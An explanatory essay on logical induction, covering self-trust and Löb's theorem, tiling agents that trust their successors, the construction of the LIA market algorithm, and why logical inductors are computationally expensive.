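With a hard threshold, the theorem would be false. Let φₙ be the sentence "my price on day *f*(*n*) will be below 50 cents". If the reasoner learns today that the later price will be 50 cents or more, she should give φₙ probability 0, but a hard-threshold self-trust rule would require at least 50%. By paradox resistance, the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, and today she thinks it about equally likely to be on either side, so the two sides of the inequality would be about 0 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

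The gradual weight avoids this because a later price that barely reaches 50 cents gets almost no weight, so both sides of the inequality approach zero. This seems to be the right result and not just a technical trick. A person who knows the exact later price has information that her later self can't use when setting that price, so on these sentences she can do better than her later self. If she is told only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, she answers about 50%.

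### What Gödel and Löb forbid

To establish that its own proofs can be trusted, a proof system would have to prove "if this system proves φ, then φ is true" for each sentence φ. When φ is a contradiction, such as 0=1, this statement amounts to "this system doesn't prove 0=1", which means that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't prove this. Löb's theorem, from 1955, covers every φ. It shows that a system with enough arithmetic can prove "if this system proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can also prove φ itself.

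The problem isn't limited to formal proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists three conditions that lead to Löb's theorem once sentences can refer to themselves:

- the agent believes everything that the logic proves
- if she believes A and "if A then B", she believes B
- if she believes A, she believes that she believes it

Standard logics of knowledge meet all three conditions and add that whatever an agent knows is true. Löb's theorem then makes every sentence provable. Standard logics of belief add only that the agent doesn't believe contradictions. This is equivalent to "if I believe a contradiction, it is true", so Löb's theorem makes these logics inconsistent too. The paper notes that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on one of these logics, and it proposes two replacements.

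High probability doesn't meet these conditions. If A and "if A then B" each have a probability of 96%, B's probability can be as low as 92%, so a reasoner can be more than 95% sure of both premises but less than 95% sure of the conclusion. The third condition holds for a logical inductor only outside the margins in the introspection theorem. The usual proof of Löb's theorem therefore fails for "I am more than 95% sure of φ".

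Self-trust gives the reasoner something like confidence in her own consistency. If φₙ is 0=1 every day, *t*ₙ is always 0, so the theorem implies that Eₙ(*w*ₙ) tends to zero. In the long run, she becomes almost certain that she won't be 96% sure of 0=1 on day *f*(*n*). Like the earlier claims about proofs of limited length, this doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because her price on any particular day can be calculated within arithmetic.

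### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem also matters for agents that build or rewrite other agents. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes an agent that creates a similar agent, which creates another, like a repeating tile. If the agents reason by proof and share the same axioms, the first can trust the second only if it proves that everything the second proves is true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent planning to modify itself can't even prove that its reasoning *before* the change is sound. The paper discusses two earlier constructions in which each agent in an infinite sequence can justify activating the next, and the agents' deductive power never falls below a fixed level. It calls these constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor".

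Self-trust avoids the obstacle for beliefs, but it is not enough to justify activating a successor. The theorem covers only the later prices of the same program, and a successor could be a different program. It also applies to lists of sentences, and only from some unspecified day on, so it is little help with a decision that an agent makes only once. And an agent can believe that its later self will have accurate beliefs without wanting that self to make the decisions.

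In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study trust in decisions directly. They say an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version when given the chance. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and look for positive results about agents that maximize expected utility. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, in which an agent asks what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face.

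In one version of this theory, the agent chooses a plan for every situation at the start. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its payoff depends only on its behavior and not on how it thinks. They find this unsatisfying, since an agent that has settled everything in advance has no later decisions left to trust. They want a result that applies even when the agent can't predict what its later self will do. The self-trust theorem is such a result for beliefs, because it doesn't require the reasoner to know what her later price will be.

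Another version chooses one action at a time and can fail to coordinate with its future self. In one example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again after being told that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it should press red as well. Both selves can therefore predict each other perfectly and still end up with $5, so accurate beliefs about one's future self don't guarantee the best outcome, and this agent would have a good reason to rewrite itself.

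Demski and colleagues first exclude such cases by assumption, then criticize their own theorem for resting on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They replace this assumption with several narrower ones, including that the agent expects "whatever my calculation picks as best" to do at least as well as any particular action it could name. It is natural to believe this about one's own calculations, but an agent that makes mistakes in reasoning may have grounds to doubt it. Demski and colleagues present all these results as preliminary sketches.

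*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated and unsigned note, says that the last of these theorems assumes logical omniscience and tries to remove the assumption by using a logical inductor. In its version, the agent's preference for modifying itself shrinks to zero on average over time. This requires the agent's estimates to come to match the rewards it receives, and its choices in different situations to be statistically independent. Without that independence, either the result must use a weaker kind of optimality or the agent must explore. The note shows no sign of peer review, so its proofs need checking before anyone relies on them.

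It is also unclear whether updateless agents would choose successors like themselves without such assumptions. A commenter on *In Defense of Open Minded UDT* thinks they probably wouldn't. *Coherent Care*, an essay by one of the people working on these theorems, raises the problem that somebody has to choose an updateless agent's starting beliefs, including which mathematical truths it should already know, because the agent judges every action by those beliefs.

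## The algorithm that satisfies the criterion

The theorems so far all assume a market that no efficient trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a market exists for every deductive process by describing a program, LIA, that calculates its prices. LIA simulates a growing set of traders and searches each day for prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing. This search is far too slow to be practical, but it always finishes.

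The program has three subroutines:

| Subroutine | Input on day *n* | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Budgeter | One trader's strategies so far, a budget of *b* dollars, earlier prices, the published sentences | That trader's strategy for day *n*, scaled down if it could lose too much |
| TradingFirm | Earlier prices, the published sentences | One combined strategy for day *n*, made from many budgeted traders |
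| MarketMaker | The combined strategy, earlier prices | The price list for day *n* |

A strategy is a set of formulas with today's prices as variables, so TradingFirm can generate it before those prices exist. MarketMaker then searches for prices to substitute into the formulas.

### A market with one sentence

Suppose there is only one sentence, priced at *p* dollars, and two traders. The first buys 2(0.9 − *p*) shares and the second buys (0.3 − *p*) shares, where a negative number means a sale:

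| Price | First trader | Second trader | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | +1.2 | 0 | +1.2 |
| $0.50 | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| $0.70 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| $0.90 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The market clears at 70 cents, where the first trader buys 0.4 shares and the second sells 0.4. This price is closer to 90 cents than to 30 because the first trader responds twice as strongly to a difference in price.

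The first trader pays 28 cents for its shares. If the deductive process later proves the sentence, the shares are worth 40 cents, so the first trader gains 12 cents and the second loses 12. If the process refutes the sentence, the first trader loses its 28 cents to the second. The two traders together gain nothing in either case.

The 12 cents affects later prices if each trader has a limit on its losses. Suppose another sentence comes up, the traders follow the same formulas, and the second trader can lose only 10 cents more. Its usual order at 70 cents would put 12 cents at risk, so it has to sell less, and the market clears at about 72 cents. Once it has lost that 10 cents, it stops trading, and the trader that was right sets the price alone, at 90 cents.

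### MarketMaker

MarketMaker handles a single trader, which may be a combination of many. Given the trader's strategy for day *n*, it returns prices at which the trader's order gains at most 2^(−*n*) dollars in any world. That limit is 50 cents on day 1 and about a tenth of a cent on day 10.

To show that such prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule for adjusting them. If the trader would buy a sentence at the current prices, the rule raises its price by the number of shares the trader would buy. If the trader would sell, the rule lowers the price in the same way. It then cuts off the result at 0 and 1:

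new price = max(0, min(1, old price + number of shares bought)).

"Logical Induction" acknowledges that adding shares to dollars is odd, but the proof uses the rule only to identify a fixed point, which is a list of prices, one for each sentence, that the rule leaves unchanged. In the one-sentence market, the combined order is 2.1 − 3*p* shares, so the rule moves a price of 50 cents to $1 and leaves a price of 70 cents where it is.

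At a fixed point, one of three things is true of each sentence:

- the trader doesn't trade it
- its price is $1 and the trader buys it
- its price is zero and the trader sells it

The trader can't gain in any of these cases, because a share bought for $1 never pays more than $1 and a share sold for nothing brings in no money.

Applying the rule repeatedly may not reach a fixed point. In *Logical inductor construction*, a set of personal notes on the proof, IssaRice describes the adjustments as a series of retries in which you set a price, see what the trader would do, and make the price slightly worse for the trader. If every step is the same size, the price can go up when the trader buys, come back down when it sells, and loop forever. IssaRice therefore suggests making each step depend on the size of the trade, since a small trade signals that a fixed point is near.

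Applying the rule repeatedly can fail. In the one-sentence market, a price of 50 cents moves to $1, then to 10 cents, then back to $1, and so on, skipping over 70 cents each time.

The proof instead uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. By this theorem, any continuous function from a solid cube to itself has at least one fixed point, however many dimensions the cube has. Here, each sentence in the strategy contributes one dimension, and the prices of those sentences are the coordinates of a point in the cube.

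With one sentence, the cube is the line from 0 to 1, and a graph of the new price against the old one shows why the theorem holds. The two prices are equal along the graph's diagonal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because no new price is below 0, and ends on or below it, because no new price is above 1. Since the curve is continuous, it must meet the diagonal, and the price where it does is a fixed point.

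The theorem applies only if the rule is continuous. If a trader bought one share below 50 cents and sold one share at 50 cents or above, the rule would change every price below 50 cents to $1 and every other price to zero, so no price would stay the same.

A market's prices must be rational numbers, but a fixed point may be irrational. For example, a trader that buys (½ − *p*²) shares stops trading only at *p* = 1/√2, or about 70.7 cents. At 70 cents, it buys a hundredth of a share and can gain at most 0.3 cents. MarketMaker's limit allows this gain through day 8, but from day 9 MarketMaker has to find a price closer to 1/√2.

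MarketMaker finds its prices by brute force. It tries finite lists of rational prices one by one. For each list, it calculates the trader's order and the value of that order under every combination of true and false for the sentences in the strategy. Because the order is continuous in the prices, every list close enough to a fixed point passes the test, so the search eventually succeeds. Sentences that the strategy doesn't mention get a price of zero.

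If MarketMaker sets the prices every day, the trader's total gain in any world is at most

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... + 1/2ⁿ < 1 dollar.

The trader therefore can't exploit the market. Defensive forecasting, an older method, also chooses its forecasts by working out how an opponent would respond to them.

### Budgeter

MarketMaker can defeat any one trader, but the criterion covers infinitely many, so LIA combines them into a single trader. If one member could lose without limit, its losses might cancel another member's gains. Budgeter therefore ensures that a trader with a budget of *b* dollars is never down by more than *b* in any plausible world.

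For each world that is plausible on day *n*, Budgeter compares two amounts. One is the money the trader has left, which is *b* plus its gains so far or minus its losses so far. The other is the amount that today's order would lose in that world. Budgeter multiplies the whole order by the smallest value, over all these worlds, of

1 / max(1, loss today / money left).

If the order makes money in a world, or loses no more than the trader has left there, that world gives a factor of 1 and requires no change. IssaRice gives the example of someone with $10 who hears from one person that she will lose $30 and from another that she will lose $50. She doesn't know who is right, so she should scale her spending to 10/50, or a fifth. She then loses $6 if the first person is right and $10 if the second is.

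Today's loss depends on today's prices, which haven't been set yet, so Budgeter returns formulas instead of fixed trade amounts. The formulas are still continuous because the factor uses only the safe reciprocal and the other permitted operations.

Budgeter then checks whether the original trader's unscaled orders would have lost *b* dollars or more in any world that was plausible at the time. If so, the budgeted copy places no further orders, so at most one of its orders is ever scaled down. Budgeter does not affect a trader that never loses as much as *b* dollars.

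Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, briefly restate the algorithm, but drop an over-budget order entirely instead of scaling it. They say this makes no difference to the algorithm, but it does in the one-sentence market. If the second trader has 10 cents left, its order would risk more than that at every price between 50 and 80 cents, so the algorithm would drop it there. Just below 80 cents, the combined order buys about 0.2 shares. At 80 cents, the second trader's order is within budget again, and the combined order sells 0.3 shares. No price clears the market, even approximately. Scaling avoids this jump and gives the price of about 72 cents.

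### TradingFirm

TradingFirm needs a list that includes every efficient trader. No general method can identify which programs run in polynomial time, so TradingFirm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and uses the polynomial as a time limit. If the polynomial is *n*² + 5, for example, then on day *n* it runs the program on input *n* for at most *n*² + 5 steps. If the program produces a valid strategy in that time, TradingFirm uses it, and otherwise that trader does nothing for the day. The resulting list contains only efficient traders and includes each of them at least once.

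Trader *k* joins the firm on day *k*, so only the first *n* traders take part on day *n*. TradingFirm includes each of them at every whole-number budget, because it can't know how much a successful trader will need to risk before its gains begin. The combined strategy for day *n* is the sum, over all traders *k* and all budgets *b*, of

2^(−*k*−*b*) × (trader *k*'s strategy with a budget of *b* dollars).

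The firm trades a quarter of the first trader's order under a $1 budget, an eighth of the same trader's order under a $2 budget, and so on. The weights add up to 1.

The program can handle the infinitely many budgets with a finite sum. From the traders' formulas, it calculates a number *C* so large that none of the first *n* traders could have lost *C* dollars by day *n*, whatever the prices. Budgets above *C* therefore don't limit a trader that day, so all copies of the trader with those budgets place the same order, and the program can add their weights together. If *C* is 3, for example, it handles the budgets of $1, $2 and $3 separately. The remaining copies have weights of 1/16, 1/32, 1/64 and so on, times 2^(−*k*), which add up to 1/8 times 2^(−*k*).

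The weights also limit the firm's losses. For each trader, a copy with budget *b* can lose *b* dollars, but its weight contains the factor 2^(−*b*). The most that all the copies can cost the firm, before the factor 2^(−*k*), is

1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + ... = 2 dollars.

The factors 2^(−*k*) add up to 1 over all the traders, so the firm is never down by more than $2 in any plausible world.

### Why no efficient trader exploits LIA

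Suppose some efficient trader exploited LIA's prices. It appears on TradingFirm's list, say as trader *k*. Missing the first *k* − 1 days changes its net worth by a limited amount, so it would still exploit the market. Its losses are also limited, so there is a budget *b* that it never uses up. The copy with that budget makes exactly the same trades as the original, so its possible gains grow without limit.

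The firm holds 2^(−*k*−*b*) of that copy. This fraction is fixed, so the firm's share of the gains also grows without limit. The firm's other holdings can lose at most $2 in total, so the firm would exploit the market too. But MarketMaker sets the prices so that the firm's total gain is always below $1. Therefore no efficient trader can exploit LIA, so LIA is a logical inductor.

The same numbers give a limit on how much any trader can win. If the firm is up by less than $1 and the other copies have lost at most $2, then the firm's share of this copy's gains is less than $3, so the copy itself has gained less than 3 × 2^(*k*+*b*) dollars. For the fifth trader on the list with a budget of $10, this limit is $98,304. For the hundredth trader with the same budget, it is more than 10³³ dollars. The limit is always finite, but it doubles with each place on the list, so a trader may make an enormous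 profit before LIA's prices improve.

### How theorems affect the prices

MarketMaker does not use the theorems that the deductive process has published. Its test covers every world, including those the process has ruled out, so it would accept a price of 50 cents for a published theorem if the combined order at that price were zero. The theorems affect prices only through Budgeter, which values each trader's past trades in the plausible worlds.

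When a trader buys shares in a sentence at a low price before its proof appears, Budgeter counts the money spent as lost in worlds where the sentence is false, until the deductive process publishes the sentence. The trader can then use that money and the profit to place larger orders, while traders that sold the sentence have less left to risk. TradingFirm's weights stay the same, but the successful traders have more influence on later prices.

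LIA works without access to what the sentences mean. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine numbering the prime sentences, so that the algorithm receives only a series of lists such as "#92305 or #19666 is true" and "#8517 is false". It develops beliefs about arithmetic if a theorem prover for arithmetic supplies the lists, or about sets if the prover works in set theory. In their abridged paper, they concede that the way their logical inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent", and leave open whether there is a more principled account of how one belief should change when another does.

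Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that the market depends on a theory chosen in advance and doesn't explain why anyone should believe that theory. They would like the reason to be that formal theories make a lot of money on the market. But LIA uses the chosen theory to determine which traders have made money, so no trader can profit by betting against the theory.

They also say that the framework gives no information about how "*x* has property *F*" relates to "some number has property *F*". This seems too strong. When the process publishes the laws of logic, the second sentence follows from the first, so its limiting price is at least as high. The framework lacks the stronger link Gaifman wanted, between a general claim and all its instances together.

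### Whether every logical inductor is a market like this

LIA is one algorithm that satisfies the criterion, and others might satisfy it by completely different means. The forum post *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* argues that a market containing every efficient trader can produce the prices of any such algorithm.

The proof adds one more trader to the market, who always places the exact opposite of the other traders' combined order. The orders then cancel at the given prices, so those prices clear the market. This fails for prices that let the others gain without limit, because the extra trader has a limited budget and would go broke. When no efficient trader exploits the prices, the others' combined gains are limited, so some finite budget is enough to cover the extra trader's losses.

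We learn less about the algorithm from this result than it may seem. The extra trader has to contain whatever information the prices contain, and the proof doesn't show that only the given prices clear the market. If the extra trader took the opposite side of the others' order at *every* price, any prices would clear the market.

In the one-sentence market, the buyer and seller balance each other, but LIA has no trader on the other side of the firm's trades. The firm may buy at $1 or sell at $0, and small trades remain because the prices are only approximate. MarketMaker takes the other side of all these trades.

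### How traders differ from ordinary experts

Ensemble methods make predictions by combining the advice of a group of experts. For example, a weather program might average forecasts from ten models and give more weight to those that have been accurate. Solomonoff's predictor is an idealized ensemble method that uses every computable hypothesis as an expert and gives simpler ones more initial weight. Each expert has to predict what will happen, so that the method can compare its prediction with the result.

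A trader can profit without predicting anything, by detecting that two of the prices all the traders have jointly produced are inconsistent, as the earlier trader did with φ and "not not φ". In an example from *Market Logic I*, a sentence S costs 50 cents and "not S" costs 45, so a trader can pay 19 cents for a fifth of a share of each, and the two holdings together are worth 20 cents. An ordinary ensemble couldn't use this trader's information, because the trader has no probability for S that could be scored.

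An earlier draft of "Logical Induction" included a rule that let traders exchange a share of S and a share of "not S" together for cash. The published version doesn't need this rule because exactly one of S and "not S" is true in every plausible world, so Budgeter already values the pair at 20 cents.

A market with two traders shows how prices can combine narrow pieces of knowledge. Let *p* be the price of S and *q* the price of "not S", in dollars. One trader values S at 70 cents and buys (0.7 − *p*) shares of it. The other uses only the rule that the two prices should add up to $1, and buys (1 − *p* − *q*) shares of each sentence. The prices must make the total orders for each sentence zero. Only the second trader orders "not S", so *p* + *q* must equal 1. The second trader then buys no shares of S either, so *p* must be 0.7 for the first trader's order to be zero. "Not S" is therefore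 priced at 30 cents, although neither trader estimates its probability.

Garrabrant and colleagues summarize this approach as "keep the experts small". A hypothesis in Solomonoff's method has to account for every observation, while a trader can specialize in one relationship. The fixed point in LIA has to take all the traders into account at once, so the prices can satisfy many relationships even if each trader tracks only one.

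## Why a logical inductor cannot be run in practice

LIA always finishes its calculations for the day, but the proof of this puts no limit on how long they take. Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)*, an introduction to the theory, explains that "computable" means only that a hypothetical computer with unbounded memory and time could follow the steps.

Garrabrant and colleagues chose their definitions for clarity rather than speed, and they give no running time for LIA. They call the running time "underspecified" because it depends heavily on the order in which the program lists traders and candidate prices. It is still possible to estimate each part of the running time and see which parts better code would remove.

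### Simulating the traders

On day *n*, LIA runs each of the first *n* trading programs on its list until the program finishes or reaches its time limit. The limits are polynomials in *n*, and the list includes every polynomial, so higher and higher powers of *n* appear as the list grows. A program with a limit of *n*¹⁰ may take 10²⁰ steps on day 100, which is more than 3,000 years at a billion steps a second. A program stuck in a loop uses its whole limit every day without producing an order, and no general method can recognize all such programs in advance.

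Simulating the traders alone takes longer than polynomial time, because for any power of *n* proposed as a limit on LIA's work, the list eventually includes a looping program whose own limit is a higher power. A programmer can keep the excess small by placing the traders with high powers very late in the list. She could also cap all traders at *n*² steps, but that would produce the "dumber" kind of inductor.

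LIA also needs the theorems published each day. In the standard example, the theorems published by day *n* are all those with proofs of at most *n* characters. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10³⁴ strings of 20 characters to check by day 20. This search is easy to avoid, because the criterion allows any deductive process that eventually publishes every theorem, including one that publishes ten a day.

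### Checking the budgets

Budgeter has to compute how much each trader could lose in any plausible world. If the trader's past orders and the published theorems involve 300 prime sentences, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, ways to assign true or false to them that Budgeter has to consider.

The underlying problem is hard even for a program that doesn't check the combinations of truth values one at a time. Suppose a trader has sold a share of one long compound claim for almost nothing, and paying out $1 on it would use up the trader's budget. To find out whether the trader could lose that dollar, Budgeter must determine whether any combination makes the claim true along with everything published so far. This is the Boolean satisfiability problem. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that a polynomial-time method for it would give a polynomial-time method for every problem whose solutions are quick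 to check. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

In practice, satisfiability solvers do much better than this suggests. They routinely settle engineering formulas with many thousands of variables by using the formulas' structure. A solver would probably handle the budgets of most simple traders quickly, but nothing guarantees this for the difficult ones.

Budgeter also runs before the day's prices exist, so it returns a formula with one scaling factor for each plausible world. With 10⁹⁰ terms, that formula is too long to write down. A better program would skip the formula and use the solver to find the worst world each time MarketMaker tries a new price list.

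### Searching for prices

MarketMaker tries price lists one by one until it finds one at which the firm's combined order can gain almost nothing. If prices are in whole cents, each sentence has 101 possible prices, so 20 sentences have 101²⁰, or about 10⁴⁰, price lists.

| Sentences | Price lists in whole cents | Time at a billion lists a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | a tenth of a microsecond |
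| 5 | 10¹⁰ | about 10 seconds |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | about 3,500 years |
| 20 | 10⁴⁰ | about 4 × 10²³ years |

Prices in whole cents soon become too coarse. The gain that MarketMaker allows halves every day, so the steps between prices have to shrink at about the same rate. With 20 sentences, halving the step makes the number of possible price lists about a million times larger. The traders' formulas can require even smaller steps, because a formula may contain a constant with many digits. For example, if an order changes by a billion shares when a price moves by a dollar, even a millionth of a dollar is too large a step.

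Part of the work on each list is unnecessary. In the paper's description, MarketMaker values the order under every combination of true and false, about a million combinations for 20 sentences. Because the test includes even contradictory combinations, the program can treat each sentence separately. If the order buys *s* shares at price *p*, it can gain at most *s*(1 − *p*) on them, and if it sells *s* shares, it can gain at most *s* × *p*. Adding up these 20 numbers gives the largest gain under any combination. The paper's proof doesn't require this shortcut, only that the search finishes.

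Going through the lists in order is also the crudest way to search. In 1967, Herbert Scarf published a method that divides the cube of possible prices into small cells and follows a path through them to an approximate fixed point. Economists have used it to calculate prices in models of whole economies. Such methods are often far faster than trying every list. But Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved in 1989 that if a method uses only a function's values at chosen points, the number of evaluations it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Here, the number of dimensions is the number of sentences.

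### How hard fixed points are

LIA can read the traders' formulas as well as evaluate them, so the 1989 result doesn't settle how hard its search is. Computer scientists study such searches using PPAD, a class of problems that Christos Papadimitriou defined in 1994. Every problem in this class is certain to have a solution, but finding one may be hard.

The defining puzzle has an enormous network of points joined into one-way lines. A short program takes any point and returns the points before and after it. Given the start of one line, the task is to find another point where some line starts or ends. The given line must end somewhere because the network is finite, but the line may have 2¹⁰⁰ points, and following it would then take longer than the age of the universe.

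Finding an approximate Brouwer fixed point is as hard as any problem in PPAD, so a polynomial-time method for finding one would give polynomial-time methods for every problem in that class. The same is true of finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Many people have looked for such a method without success.

The paper doesn't discuss PPAD, but a short argument connects MarketMaker to it. For any function *F* that turns price lists into price lists using only the permitted operations, a trader can set its order for each sentence to *F*'s price minus the current price. If *F* would raise a price *p* by *s* dollars, the trader buys *s* shares. Since *F* never returns a price above $1, *p* is at least *s* below $1, and the trader can gain at least *s* × *s* dollars. If MarketMaker limits the total gain to a millionth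 of a dollar, *s* is at most a thousandth of a dollar. The same reasoning covers prices that *F* would lower. MarketMaker's prices are therefore an approximate fixed point of *F*, and a MarketMaker that ran in polynomial time on every strategy would solve every problem in PPAD.

LIA at least avoids the seemingly harder problem of getting close to an exact fixed point. In 2007, Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis defined a class called FIXP for exact fixed points of functions built from arithmetic operations, maximums and minimums. These points can be irrational, like the price of 1/√2 in the earlier example, so a program can only approximate them. Getting close to one is stricter than finding prices that hardly move, because prices can hardly move and still be far from any exact fixed point. MarketMaker only needs prices that hardly move, since it accepts any prices at which the possible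 gain is small enough.

These results cover the worst case. They don't show that the firm's orders are hard to handle on a typical day, and a market with a few simple traders may well clear quickly.

### Late starts and tiny weights

Even with unlimited computing power on each day, LIA would take an extremely long time to use most of its traders. Suppose the traders are listed in order of description length, and one trader's program and time limit take 100 bits to write down, or about a dozen characters of text. There are about 10³⁰ shorter descriptions, so this trader is at roughly position 10³⁰ and places its first order around that day. If LIA completed one day every second, that would take about 3 × 10²² years. The trader's weight would then be less than 2 to the power of −10³⁰, a number with about 3 × 10²⁹ zeros after the decimal point.

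Starting every trader earlier would give LIA more traders to simulate each day. If all 100-bit traders joined on day 100, LIA would have to simulate about 10³⁰ programs that day. A designer can do better by choosing the order of the traders, because the proof works for any computable list that includes every efficient trader. For example, she could put a thousand hand-written traders first and leave the rest in order of length.

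The weights are also much smaller than they need to be. The proof requires only that they have a finite sum, so 1/(*k*(*k*+1)) would work as well as 2^(−*k*) for trader *k*. The new weights also add up to 1 but shrink far more slowly.

The traders in the proofs are slow for a similar reason. Consider a trader that buys theorems priced at 90 cents or less, and suppose it is the hundredth on the list. In the paper's version it never holds more than one open share, so each purchase of a full share gains at least 10 cents. A bolder version could start with $1 and put all its money into each purchase, which would multiply its wealth by at least 10/9 each time. The earlier limit on what any trader can win from LIA now limits how often each version can profit from the mistake:

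| Size of purchase | Weights 2^(−*k*) | Weights 1/(*k*(*k*+1)) |
|---|---|---|
| One share | about 10³² times | about 1.2 million times |
| All its money | about 680 times | about 110 times |

These figures are not in the paper, but they follow from its accounting of the firm's gains and losses, with a budget of $2 for either version. Much of LIA's slowness to learn therefore comes from choices that keep the proofs short. The table shows the number of mistakes, not how long they take. The trader has to wait for each theorem to be settled before it buys the next, so there is still no limit on how long 110 mistakes could take.

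### Whether the criterion itself forces the cost

No logical inductor for a theory like Peano arithmetic can compute all its prices in polynomial time, as sentences about the market's own prices show. A cleverly designed one might still need much less computation than LIA.

Let χₙ be true exactly when its own price on day *n* is below 50 cents, and suppose that some program calculates this price in time polynomial in *n*. A trader's program has polynomial time to prepare its order, so it can calculate the price too. If the price will be below 50 cents, the trader's program writes the order "buy one share of χₙ". Otherwise, it writes "sell one share of χₙ". Like the earlier trader that switched abruptly at 50 cents, this trader wins every bet and exploits the market.

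The continuity rule doesn't stop this trader. The rule requires the quantity a trader orders to be a continuous function of the prices. This trader does its calculation in advance and then orders exactly one share, which is a constant and therefore continuous. The market is protected only if traders don't have time to calculate its prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues don't state this lower bound in their discussion of running time, but it follows directly from their definitions.

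A different argument, also absent from the paper, reaches the same conclusion without any self-reference. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that programs can solve more problems if they have more time. For every power *d*, there is a list of yes-or-no questions, one for each *n*, that some program answers in about *n*^(*d*+1) steps but no program answers in about *n*^*d* steps. A polynomial-time trader can run the slower program and bet on its answers, so from some day on the market must price each right answer near $1. If the market took only about *n*^*d* steps to set those prices, then reading off the prices would be a way to answer the questions faster than any program can. (A programmer could fill in the finitely many early answers by hand.)

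Critch's slides list efficiency among the goals that earlier researchers had set, and define it as running in polynomial time, preferably quadratic. A logical inductor cannot run in polynomial time if it must also prevent every polynomial-time trader from exploiting it. It can be both efficient and unexploitable only if the traders have less computing time than it does.

Slowing the market down doesn't help. If LIA needed an enormous number of steps to calculate its next price list, it could republish the old list every day until the new one was ready, which would keep each day's work small. But the traders' time limits grow with the number of days that have passed, so the traders would also have more time. Eventually they could calculate the prices themselves and win every bet on χₙ.

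These arguments show only that no fixed power of *n* can bound a logical inductor's running time. They don't rule out a running time such as *n*^(log *n*), which eventually exceeds every fixed power but grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ. LIA's exhaustive searches take far longer than that, and it is unclear how much of the difference a better algorithm could remove. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long a logical inductor takes each day and how quickly its prices approach their limits, but they leave others to work out what it is.

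### Giving the traders more or less time

If weaker traders allow a cheaper market, it matters how much the market loses by facing them. The forum post *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes*, by one of the paper's authors, suggests that the loss is mainly one of time. It starts with an ordinary logical inductor, which is safe from polynomial-time traders, and looks at its prices only on days 2^(2ⁿ). If those days are renumbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the result is a market that is safe from exponential-time traders:

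| Day in the new market | Day in the original market |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 256 |
| 4 | 65,536 |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion |
| 6 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

The deductive process skips the same days. No exponential-time trader can exploit the new market. Suppose one did, and its program took at most *c* × 2^(*n*^*c*) steps to prepare for day *n*, for some constant *c*. Day *n* of the new market is day 2^(2ⁿ) of the original, where a polynomial-time trader may take at least 2^(2ⁿ) steps. For large *n*, this is enough to run the exponential-time program in full. A polynomial-time trader could therefore copy the exponential-time trader's orders on those days, do nothing in between, and exploit the original market, which is impossible.

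The converse of the theorem is false. A market could be safe from exponential-time traders on days 4, 16, 256 and so on, yet its prices could be so erratic on the days in between that they never converge.

According to the post, the result generalizes to other pairs of time limits. It should then also apply to a market that is safe only from traders whose programs run in linear time, meaning in a number of steps at most proportional to *n*. If we looked at this market only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it would be safe from polynomial-time traders. A market with weaker traders can therefore do less computation each day and still offer the usual guarantees, but on days that are further and further apart.

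According to the post, a single "universal" inductor could be used to construct all the others. Conditioning its prices on a set of axioms would give a logical inductor for the theory with those axioms, and skipping days would give one that more powerful traders cannot exploit.

### Why no program can calculate a deadline

Faster computers would let a logical inductor complete more days, but its users still couldn't calculate how many days they need. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for every logical inductor over a theory that can describe computations.

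Suppose a program could calculate deadlines. Given a sentence φ and a margin, it returns a day after which the price of φ stays within that margin of $1, provided φ is a theorem. If φ isn't a theorem, the program may return any day at all. To find out whether φ is a theorem, one could then run two searches side by side:

- a proof search, which goes through all proofs looking for a proof of φ
- a deadline search, which goes through the margins 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, looking for a day after the deadline on which the price of φ is still outside the margin

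If φ is a theorem, the proof search succeeds. The deadline search never does, because the price of a theorem meets all its deadlines.

Now suppose φ is not a theorem. By non-dogmatism, its limiting price is below $1, for example 70 cents. The price eventually stays below 75 cents, so on some day after the deadline for the margin of 1/4, it is still outside that margin. The deadline search finds such a day and stops. One of the two searches always succeeds, and which one succeeds shows whether φ is a theorem. But no program can decide this for every sentence, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

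Any computable method whose probabilities approach 1 for theorems and for nothing else has this problem, not only logical induction. For example, the earlier procedure keeps every sentence at probability 0 until it finds a proof. If someone could calculate how long it might need to prove a given sentence if that sentence is a theorem, she could wait that long and conclude that a sentence still at 0 was not a theorem, but no algorithm can decide this for every sentence.

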